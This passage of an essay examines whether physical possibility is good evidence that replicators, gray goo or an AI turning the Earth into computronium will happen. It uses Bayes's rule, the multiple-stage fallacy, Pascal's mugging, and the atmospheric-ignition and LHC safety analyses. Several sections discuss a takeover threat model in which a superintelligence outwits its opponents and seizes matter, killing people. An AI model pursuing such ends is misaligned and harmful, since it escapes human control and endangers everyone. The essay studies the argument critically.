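Fourmilab's review of Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance* points out that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance systems. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler as saying that early engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminum structures well before they could make them. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fueled rocket in 1926, and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's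 paper. In a 2013 article for the Oxford Martin School, Drexler compared his own technology with early rocketry and warned that "revolutionary results will not come quickly".

Rockets are still too favorable a comparison for replicators. Tsiolkovsky had to show that a vehicle could reach a certain speed, while an argument for free-living replicators has to show that one small body can find food, digest it, build accurately and repair itself. The example also suffers from selection bias, since people remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets worked.

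### Feynman's speck of dust

Proponents also often cite a calculation from Feynman's 1959 talk on making things small, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He asked how much space all the world's books would need. He assumed 24 million volumes, each as long as a volume of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and arrived at 10¹⁵ bits. He then allowed about 100 atoms per bit, reasoning that a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms should keep the information from being lost as atoms wander.

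Storing the books would take 10¹⁷ atoms. A cubic meter of ordinary metal contains about 5 × 10²⁸ to 9 × 10²⁸ atoms, so the books would fit in a cube a little over a tenth of a millimeter wide. Feynman gave 1/200 of an inch, or 0.127 millimeters, and called it the smallest speck of dust the eye can make out.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this speck with a modern 2-terabyte microSD card. The card holds 17.6 trillion bits, or 1/57 of Feynman's total, in what they describe as a storage element 0.6 millimeters wide. On those figures, Feynman's speck is about 6,000 times denser, closer to four orders of magnitude than the three they mention. The true gap is probably much larger. Current flash chips store roughly 20 to 30 billion bits per square millimeter, so the card must contain hundreds of square millimeters of chip. Feynman's speck is several million times denser than the card as a whole.

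This does not refute Feynman, who said he was discussing only what the laws of physics allow, not how to do it. He also had an existence proof in DNA, which by his count uses only about 50 atoms per bit. In one of the experiments Rintamaki lists, researchers in 2016 stored a kilobyte by moving individual gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. A kilobyte is only about a hundred-billionth of Feynman's library.

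Feynman's timing was much less reliable. He imagined telling Caltech's librarian that in ten years all 120,000 of her volumes could fit on one library card. By his method of counting, they contain about 5 trillion bits. The first microSD card that could hold that much went on sale in 2019, sixty years after the talk. He also offered $1,000 to the first person to shrink a page of print 25,000 times, and nobody collected the prize until 1985. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that physical possibility "is no proof that engineers will be able to do it".

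### Given the right knowledge

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more generally that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. He reasons that if a transformation remained out of reach whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature and would need an explanation. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.

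The condition "given the right knowledge" can contain the entire difficulty. One example is a file locked with a random 1,024-bit key, if nobody can open it without finding the key by trial. No physical law forbids opening the file, and someone who knows the key can do it in a moment. Someone who doesn't could use a quantum computer, which cuts the number of steps to roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. Even at 3 × 10⁷⁵ steps per second, the limit for a computer with the whole mass of the Earth, the search would take about 10⁷¹ years. Deutsch's claim is true of this file but gives no reason to expect that anyone will open it. He holds that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, so he would not treat his principle as a forecast.

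The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closer to a forecast with the technological completion conjecture, in his essay "The Future of Humanity" (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasons that general progress makes neglected projects easier, until even a small effort is enough. He acknowledges that the conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people tried. The conjecture also covers only capabilities, so it does not imply that anyone who could release gray goo would do so.

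Some simple mathematics shows how little "eventually" says about any particular date. Let λ be the chance per year that somebody makes the necessary breakthrough. The chance that it happens within t years is

1 − e^(−λt).

If λ is one in a hundred, the chance over a century is 63 percent, and if λ is one in a million, it is 0.01 percent. Both approach certainty if development continues forever. Now suppose that development may also end permanently, with a chance μ each year. The breakthrough then comes first with probability

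λ/(λ + μ).

If μ is one in a thousand, this is 91 percent for the easier breakthrough and 0.1 percent for the harder one. Neither Deutsch nor Bostrom gives a value for λ or μ. People who expect a superintelligence to build replicators are in effect predicting that it would make λ very large, and they need separate evidence for that.

Hanson makes the same complaint about Drexler in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that physics allows advanced nanotechnology and admires *Nanosystems*, but says that Drexler's method is little help in predicting how soon the technology will arrive. Drexler's conclusions are consistent with a few more centuries of growth at present rates, or with a tenfold slowdown and millennia of slow progress. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, leaving one to three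 centuries to go. (At a steady pace, his figures imply about 60 to 240 more years.) One reader replied that the estimate assumed human researchers and that machine intelligence could shorten the wait considerably.

### When experts said "impossible"

Supporters of ambitious technology often point to experts who declared something impossible shortly before it happened. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine was beyond the means of the time. He reasoned that doubling a machine's size in every direction makes it eight times heavier but gives it only four times the wing area.

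Newcomb's geometry was correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed. A machine twice as large can stay up by flying √2 times as fast, or about 41 percent faster. Newcomb had combined his geometric scaling rule with an unsound assumption about what engines and wings could do.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was thinking of experiments that fired particles at atoms, in which most particles missed and the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about those experiments, but he did not know about nuclear fission, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split others. Researchers discovered fission in 1938, and a team in Chicago had a reactor running by December 1942.

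Even a mathematical proof can mislead people in this way. Feynman mentioned theorems showing that the electron microscopes of his time had reached their theoretical limit of resolution. He noticed that the theorems assumed lenses with steady fields that were symmetrical around an axis, and asked why the fields had to be symmetrical. In the late 1990s, engineers got past the limit by using lenses whose fields lacked this symmetry.

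In October 2000 Smalley warned that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong", and that those who call it possible are probably underestimating how long it will take. Eleven months later he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* prints the two remarks together.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that skeptics are often right that a technology is further away than optimists think. But they conclude from this history that skeptics have tended to be wrong to say "never" when the task is concrete, any method of doing it counts, and the laws of physics permit it. Newcomb and Rutherford fit this pattern. Each ruled out a goal because the methods he knew about looked hopeless.

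Such examples cannot show how often claims of impossibility fail, because people remember the ones that failed and forget the rest. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and no one has built a working one since. The law of conservation of energy, which came later, explains why. It rules out perpetual motion by any mechanism, so a better design cannot overturn the Academy's judgment the way one overturned Newcomb's argument.

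Smalley's "never" is the same kind of claim as Newcomb's, because he argued from the difficulty of particular chemical methods. He did not prove that assemblers are impossible, but it doesn't follow that anyone can build one. Showing that replicators can never outperform bacteria requires a physical law or a calculation that covers every design, but weaker evidence can support the claim that such replicators are unlikely. That evidence includes the short list of reactions that work and the small number of atoms that anyone has placed.

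## Why is "not forbidden by physics" a weak test of plausibility?

Tsiolkovsky's argument from physical law was strong because it included numbers and showed a wide margin. The physical-possibility test is much less demanding and has at least five weaknesses. Its defenders have a reasonable reply to each, but most replies depend on evidence that the test does not provide.

### Incompatible futures all pass

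No known law of physics stops a superintelligence from turning the Earth into computronium, turning it into paperclips (Nick Bostrom's example of a trivial goal pursued without limit), or keeping it as a nature reserve and doing its computing elsewhere. All three outcomes pass the test, but at most one can happen to the whole planet.

The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. If a thousand such outcomes pass the test, their average probability is at most 0.1 percent, and the test gives no reason to put any of them above that average. Dividing the probability equally does not help, because the shares depend on how somebody writes the list. A list of "computronium" and "anything else" gives computronium 50 percent, but splitting "anything else" into nine outcomes cuts that to 10 percent.

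The best reply is that someone warning about AI does not have to predict which outcome will happen. People would die in both the computronium case and the paperclip case, so the two probabilities can be added together, along with those of every other fatal outcome. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the danger because computronium sounds too specific. But the argument then depends on how much of the total probability belongs to fatal outcomes, and physical possibility can't settle that, because physics allows the nature reserve as well as the paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks most of the probability belongs to fatal outcomes because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter, which is a claim about motives.

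### What a pass is worth

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a scenario gains by passing. If H is the claim that the scenario will happen, then

P(H | pass) = P(pass | H) × P(H) / P(pass).

Suppose that H starts at 1 percent. Everything that really happens obeys the laws of nature, so P(pass | H) is 1. Suppose also that 95 percent of the proposals that never happen would pass too, since most failed ideas fail for reasons other than physics. Then

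P(H | pass) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0105,

and the probability rises from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent.

Failing the test changes a proposal's probability far more than passing it does. A failure would reduce the probability to zero if people always applied the laws of physics correctly, but they sometimes make mistakes, as Newcomb did with flying machines. If one in a thousand of the things that do happen would wrongly fail, a failure lowers the probability from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent, a factor of about 50, while a pass raises it by a twentieth. The test is therefore useful for rejecting proposals, and the Paris Academy used the same kind of reasoning against perpetual motion.

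When P(pass | H) is 1, the rule reduces to dividing the old probability by P(pass), the confidence that the scenario would pass. People who were already nearly sure it would pass learn almost nothing when it does. In the case of computronium they learn nothing at all, because it is defined as the best computer that physics allows and so cannot fail.

A defender of the test can answer that some people do learn something from it. Readers who believed Smalley's "never" might have thought there was a 50 percent chance that physics permits advanced replicators. If they became convinced that it does, they should double their probability of gray goo. Passing a more demanding test is also stronger evidence. If only 10 percent of the proposals that never happen could survive a detailed engineering calculation, surviving one would raise a proposal's probability from 1 percent to about 9 percent. That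 is a reason to give Drexler's exploratory engineering more weight than the observation that no law forbids something. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has compiled a list of past proposals and counted how many would have passed.

### Six steps and ten routes

The argument that a self-improving AI will convert the Earth has six steps, from AI speeding up AI research to an AI that no longer needs people. The chance that all six hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each step has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a 26 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it has a 1.6 percent chance. So someone can find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

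Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Trump won the nomination in July 2016.

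Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes:

- People estimate each stage from what they believe today. They should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened, and revise their beliefs as much as that surprise would require.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome that skip some of the listed stages.
- They avoid figures such as 95 percent for fear of sounding overconfident, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

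The first mistake can be very large. Suppose that all six steps depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a superintelligence would find hard engineering easy. There is a 50 percent chance that it would, in which case each step has a 90 percent chance, and otherwise each has a 10 percent chance. Every step taken alone still has a 50 percent chance. But the chance that all six hold is now

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27 percent,

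about 17 times the figure for independent steps. The third mistake matters too. Six steps at 95 percent each give 74 percent, so a cautious person who rounds every 95 down to 80 cuts the answer by almost two-thirds.

Alternative routes can make a similar difference. If ten independent routes lead to the same disaster and each has a 1.6 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.984¹⁰ ≈ 15 percent.

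This reply suits Yudkowsky's case well, because he offers his scenarios as lower bounds.

The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the same trick works in the other direction. An alarmed writer can raise the estimate by adding routes, just as a skeptic can lower it by adding stages. The routes are also rarely independent. Suppose that all ten routes need the same first three steps (faster AI research, a superintelligence, and a goal that favors taking matter) and differ only in the last three. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the total falls from 15 percent to about 9 percent. Adding more routes can never raise it above 12.5 percent, the chance that all three shared steps happen.

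Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the word "fallacy" because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the errors lie in the numbers people put in. One reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Yudkowsky's "egregious example" was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied some 30 probabilities to judge whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and other readers could not see that he had made the mistakes Yudkowsky described. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives answers that are systematically too low for events such as an AI takeover, and its author was 75 percent confident of being largely right.

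The probability depends on how the steps are related, how many routes there are and what the routes have in common, and physical law doesn't settle any of these. The objection that many steps are required therefore cannot show that the probability is low.

### When "not forbidden" means "not checked"

Before Freitas published his calculation in 2000, no physical law was known to rule out replicators that would consume the living world in a few days, give off 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built, and keep the Earth near 300 K. Each of these properties is possible on its own, but together they exceed the waste-heat limit. The scenario was considered plausible for 14 years after *Engines of Creation* because nobody had calculated how much heat the replicators would release.

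Many drawings of perpetual motion machines look plausible because every wheel, weight and magnet obeys the laws of physics. The error appears only when somebody adds up the forces on the whole machine. A free-living diamondoid replicator would be far more complicated, and nobody has a complete design to check. The claim that no known law forbids one is therefore based partly on physics and partly on how little work anyone has done.

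Climate scientists face a similar problem with worst cases, which the philosopher Gregor Betz described as a dilemma in *Varieties of Possibility* (2009). If scientists count as possible only what they have shown to be possible, they may miss a disaster that nobody has studied. If they count everything they have not shown to be impossible, the list is endless. Betz avoids the dilemma by using different terms for these two kinds of possibility. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, he explains that scientists "verify" a possibility when they show that it is consistent with background knowledge, and "falsify" it when that knowledge shows it to be false. Any other possibility has merely been stated.

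Machines from earlier in this history fall into the three groups. The existence of algae verifies that a micron-wide machine can copy itself using sunlight. The conservation of energy falsifies perpetual motion. A dry diamondoid replicator that eats anything and copies itself in 100 seconds has only been described. The algae and the diamondoid replicator both pass the physical-possibility test, even though only the algae have been shown to work.

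The philosopher Joel Katzav proposes a stricter standard in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023). Under this standard, a claim is possible only if nobody knows it to be false and it fits at least approximate knowledge of how its subject basically works. Scientists must show that something like the actual circumstances, together with something like the actual laws or mechanisms, could bring the event about. In one of Katzav's examples from real research, two scientists ran a three-dimensional model in which tall ice cliffs collapse one after another, to establish that Antarctica might add more than a meter to sea level by 2100.

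In a later paper, *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav explains that without such a standard, ignorance alone can make something count as possible. For example, a six-year-old cannot rule out that the child next door has hacked an offline Minecraft world and improves its graphics at night, while the computer is off, because the six-year-old knows so little about hacking. Anyone who planned around every possibility of this kind would have too many to consider, most of which could never happen.

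Possibility theory, a mathematical alternative to probability, expresses the same point in symbols. It gives a statement A two numbers. The possibility Π(A) is 1 if nothing known counts against A and 0 if A is impossible. The necessity is N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), which is above 0 only if something known counts against A's being false. On a common reading, which Katzav rejects for climate science, the probability of A lies between them:

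N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A).

If nothing known rules out gray goo, its possibility is 1. Nothing known rules out a future without gray goo either, so the necessity of gray goo is 0. The formula therefore only places its probability between 0 and 1, where every probability lies.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who gives a coin 50:50 odds after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives 50:50 odds on two obscure teams that have never met. The numbers are the same, but only the statistician has evidence. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a similar lack of evidence about self-replicating nanosystems. Nobody knows whether they will ever be feasible or what they would look like, so he thinks the ordinary tools of risk analysis, which need meaningful probabilities,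 cannot handle them.

However, an unverified possibility may still be real. The day after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. He knew of no element that would sustain one, and the first ones he considered were wrong. Under Katzav's standard he had nothing to report, yet nine years later the reactor in Chicago was running. The climatologist Judith Curry accepts that verified possibilities have a higher standing, but argues in *What's the worst case?* (2019) that unverified ones may be the most informative for managing risks. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) also treats ignoring relevant possibilities as a mistake in its own right.

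Another objection is that people need to weigh possibilities by their probability to make decisions. Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, opposes replacing probabilities with possibilities. On Katzav's account, Dethier's main point is that a simplified model can still be the best guide anyone has. Both objections are sound. They justify studying gray goo and roughly estimating its probability, but they don't justify treating "nobody has ruled it out" as that estimate.

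### Cost, time, opposition and motive

Twelve people walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and then nobody did for at least half a century. Physics allowed it throughout, and engineers had proved they could do it, but governments stopped paying because they no longer had a good enough reason to go. The physical-possibility test misses such changes because it doesn't cover what a project costs, how long it takes, who wants it or who might try to stop it.

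Opposition matters especially in a scenario about a weapon or a hostile AI. The defenses that Freitas and Bradbury proposed are as physically possible as the replicators they are meant to stop. Anyone who takes the attack seriously because physics allows it has to take the defense seriously for the same reason. The question is then one of speed, resources and who moves first.

Defenders reply that a superintelligence changes every item on the list. It could pay for its own projects, think through a century of research in days, outwit its opponents and always have a reason to acquire matter. If so, the human obstacles that ended the Moon landings would matter little. This argument is serious, but each part of it is a claim about AI rather than physics. Some readers doubt that a superintelligence could replace years of laboratory work, and showing that the finished machine would break no physical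 law doesn't address that doubt.

### "If" and "then"

Some philosophers think discussion of remote technologies goes wrong before anyone estimates a probability. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a common kind of sentence that begins with a possible development ("if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years") and ends with a demand on the present ("we need to prepare for an age of abundance"). By the end, the "if" has been dropped, and an imagined future competes with actual problems for attention.

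Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science writing mainly about human enhancement, traces the slide partly to an assumption that is central to gray goo and computronium. Many promises about nanotechnology, he says, assume without examination that engineers can build anything that does not contradict the laws of nature. He also complains that this reverses the burden of proof. People worried about global warming had to produce evidence of a trend before anyone would act, but those worried about a speculative technology ask doubters to prove that it will not come.

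Nordmann's example of the reversal is Bostrom's argument that assuming artificial intelligence is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concludes that we should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann calls this an inference from a lack of certainty to equal probability. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but his judgment about AI has aged badly. He described such machines as "something that remains incredible", and less than twenty years later AI systems are proving famous conjectures.

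Another of Nordmann's examples turned out similarly. According to the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, paralyzed patients could transmit 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits per minute four years later, and at a similar rate of progress the technology might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought there was no real trend to extend, because steering a device by concentration is not a step toward communicating thoughts. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but it was a much better guide than dismissal would have been. Nordmann was right on one point, since the implant decodes attempts to move the mouth rather than thoughts.

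Nordmann's practical argument is that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that people should not waste it on incredible futures. Richard Jones takes up this point in *Against nanoethics*, where molecular nanotechnology is one of those futures. Hansson partly agrees. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, he accepts extreme examples in basic moral philosophy, where they can test whether a principle holds everywhere. He thinks they are harder to justify in applied ethics and can do harm by drawing attention away from urgent problems. By 2016 critics had made the same criticism of gray goo, according to CBHD's *Sci-Fi & Tech Assessment* (2016), a summary of a talk at a bioethics center.

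The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that how speculative a scenario is should not decide whether ethicists consider it. If they considered only what already exists or is likely to arrive soon, scientists would get no guidance about which technologies to pursue, because they make that choice before the technology exists. Roache thinks people should direct their concern to wherever it would protect or promote the most value. Sometimes that will be a current problem, but ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can also justify preparing for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough.

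Roache has the stronger argument on the general principle. Because attention is scarce, it should go where it does the most good, and that depends on more than how probable an event is. Nordmann's warning about the missing "if" still applies, because anyone who follows Roache's advice needs an honest estimate of how likely the event is. The Royal Society's 2004 report supports both of them. It gave nanoparticles priority over gray goo, but the working group could set gray goo aside only because its members had spent some time thinking about it.

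### Small chances of extinction

Roache's point about very bad events leads to the most common defense of taking gray goo seriously. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by its size. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of 8,300 lives, before counting later generations or other species. Most governments would spend a good deal to prevent an accident certain to kill 8,300 people.

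The philosopher John Broome makes this argument about climate change in *A Small Chance of Disaster*. Warming of around 10°C would eventually melt most of Antarctica and raise the sea by about 70 meters, and the Earth could no longer support billions of people. Broome considers this unlikely but thinks it may matter more than the likely outcomes. A blog post from Oxford, *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, applies the same reasoning to particle physics. A physicist who calls a world-ending accident "ridiculous" could mean that it is impossible or only that it is very unlikely, and the post argues that being very unlikely is not enough to dismiss it.

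It is hard to say how small a probability must be before we can ignore it. Yudkowsky introduced this problem in 2007 under the name "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If Pascal gives the promise any fixed, nonzero probability p, and the wallet is worth w, then an expected-value calculation favors paying once the reward exceeds w/p.

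Gray goo would make a good threat for such a mugger. Suppose a stranger holds up a vial, says it contains replicators, and demands $100 not to open it. No known law of physics rules this out. At $10 million per life, the world's population is worth about $8 × 10¹⁶, so paying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one in 800 trillion. Hardly anyone could honestly rule out a reduction that small. By this reasoning we should pay the stranger and anyone else who makes the same threat. The essay *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* raises the question of how large a probability has to be before it deserves a response.

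One answer is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Versions of the precautionary principle usually include a similar rule, requiring a minimum of evidence before a threat counts. But with a purely numerical threshold, people can ignore many small risks that add up to a large one. If they ignore every risk below one in a thousand, they will ignore a thousand separate risks of one in ten thousand, which together have almost a 10 percent chance of producing at least one disaster.

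A better answer is to consider the risks of both paying and refusing. A second stranger might threaten to open a vial if we *do* pay the first, and that threat is just as compatible with physics. Without evidence for one over the other, the two threats cancel out. Real precautions can also carry risks on both sides. If friendly AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky thought in 2001, then delaying AI could have caused a disaster instead of preventing one. To judge a precaution, we need to know whether it makes disaster more or less likely, and by how much, which only evidence about the particular danger can settle.

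The mugging objection is therefore strong against someone who argues that gray goo is very unlikely but that we should act because nobody can rule it out. It has little force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They do not need to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but they do need evidence that the probability is high.

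## How have other physically possible catastrophes been judged?

Physicists deciding whether to test the first atomic bomb had to consider whether it could set the atmosphere on fire, something nobody had ever seen happen. Scientists have since faced similar decisions about particle colliders and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. In each case they asked more than whether physics allowed the disaster, and their methods also work, up to a point, on gray goo and computronium.

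### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The energy released would heat the neighboring air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Like gray goo, it would sustain itself by consuming something that is everywhere.

Wartime calculations persuaded the project's leaders that this would not happen, and they tested the bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument a year later in a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. They therefore compared the two rates at every temperature and called the ratio the safety factor:

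S = (rate of energy loss) / (rate of energy gain).

The fire can spread only if S falls below 1. The energy gain comes from fusion, and the loss comes mainly from radiation that hot electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so it escapes instead of keeping the region hot.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch, that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (a high figure), and that all this energy stays where the reaction occurs. Even so, they concluded that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

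The lowest calculated safety factor was about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. A ball of air would need a radius of about 57 meters to retain much of its fusion energy. Heating that ball to such a temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel, whereas the first bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger ball, collisions between electrons and light would remove even more energy.

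The factor of 1.6 is small partly because it already includes the exaggerations. The physicists still called for more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore laboratory in California, asked what it would take to make a planet burn. They found that the oceans would ignite if they contained 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and somebody set off a bomb of 20 million megatons, which is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested.

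Freitas's heat limit on replicators is weaker than the energy-loss limit on fusion, because a fusion reaction stops if it loses energy too fast, while overheated replicators can slow down and continue.

### Experiments that nature has already run

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. In certain theories with extra dimensions, its collisions could produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly, but one that survived might sink into the Earth and grow. People also feared that the collisions would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would turn the nuclei it touched into more of itself. A strangelet resembles gray goo more closely than a black hole does.

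The basic reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause equally violent collisions all the time. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) estimates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two major detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so nature has repeated the whole program about

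3 × 10²² / (2 × 10¹⁷) = 150,000 times

on the Earth alone, and about a billion times on the Sun.

There is a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and may pass straight through the planet. The collider's beams meet head-on and could leave something slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed the gap with three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

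1. Basic quantum principles imply that these black holes decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. If they don't decay, most would start with an electric charge. The Earth would stop charged black holes even when cosmic rays had made them, so its survival shows that they are harmless. A black hole could escape this argument by losing its charge, but the process that would remove the charge relies on the same physics as the decay.
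3. If black holes are somehow both stable and neutral, cosmic rays must also have made them on white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume it.

The third argument depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was in danger. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls within at least one of them. To be safe, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star.

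Some stars cannot serve as evidence because their strong magnetic fields slow cosmic rays before they hit. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that neutron stars proved inconclusive for this reason, and that the argument relies on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age.

Bacteria provide the closest equivalent to the cosmic-ray evidence in the case of gray goo. They have copied themselves for billions of years without turning all other life into bacteria, which is good evidence against a runaway replicator of a kind that evolution can easily produce. But the natural experiment has to match the artificial one, as the problem of fast and slow black holes shows. Evolution has never produced a machine made of dry diamondoid, so the history of life is much weaker evidence against a runaway replicator of that kind.

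### What does survival prove?

The cosmic-ray argument has a second weakness when it relies on the Earth's survival. Nobody can observe the past destruction of their own world, so every observer will find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) concludes that the Earth's long history gives a false sense of security, because even if the average neighborhood in space were sterilized every 10,000 years, the survivors would find no such event in their own planet's past. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) adds that people who estimate such risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate them.

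The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He argues that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could have had different evidence. Suppose that planet-killing disasters are either rare, giving a planet a 90 percent chance of lasting as long as the Earth has, or common, giving it a 1 percent chance. Someone who starts out undecided should, on Thomas's view, end up believing that they are rare with probability

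0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 99 percent.

On the opposing view, the probability stays at 50 percent because survival is all anyone could have observed. Its supporters compare us to someone fishing with a net whose holes are six inches wide, who learns nothing about small fish by catching only large ones. Thomas replies that the comparison leaves out a second piece of evidence, that we exist at all after so long. If the net had been designed to catch every fish in the pond, its wide holes would be a sign that the pond has no small fish.

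Thomas's reply seems right to me as a matter of ordinary probability, but scientists can avoid the dispute by using objects whose destruction we would have survived.

Old white dwarfs are one example. Tegmark and Bostrom add the solar system's other planets, which still have normal gravity and so have not collapsed into black holes.

These objects cannot be used to estimate the risk of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy observers at the moment they could first see it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead rely on the Earth having formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that natural disasters of this kind strike less than once per billion years, and that the yearly risk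 from accelerators is below one in a trillion. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that a disaster that only destroys existing planets does not make late-forming planets any rarer. The objection is correct but does not apply to vacuum decay, which would also destroy regions where no planet had formed yet.

Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limit does not cover nanotechnology. A danger that begins with an invention leaves no trace in the earlier record, so neither side of this dispute can cite the Earth's age as evidence that diamondoid replicators are safe.

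### The chance that the argument is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2010, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The full probability is

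P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported figure.

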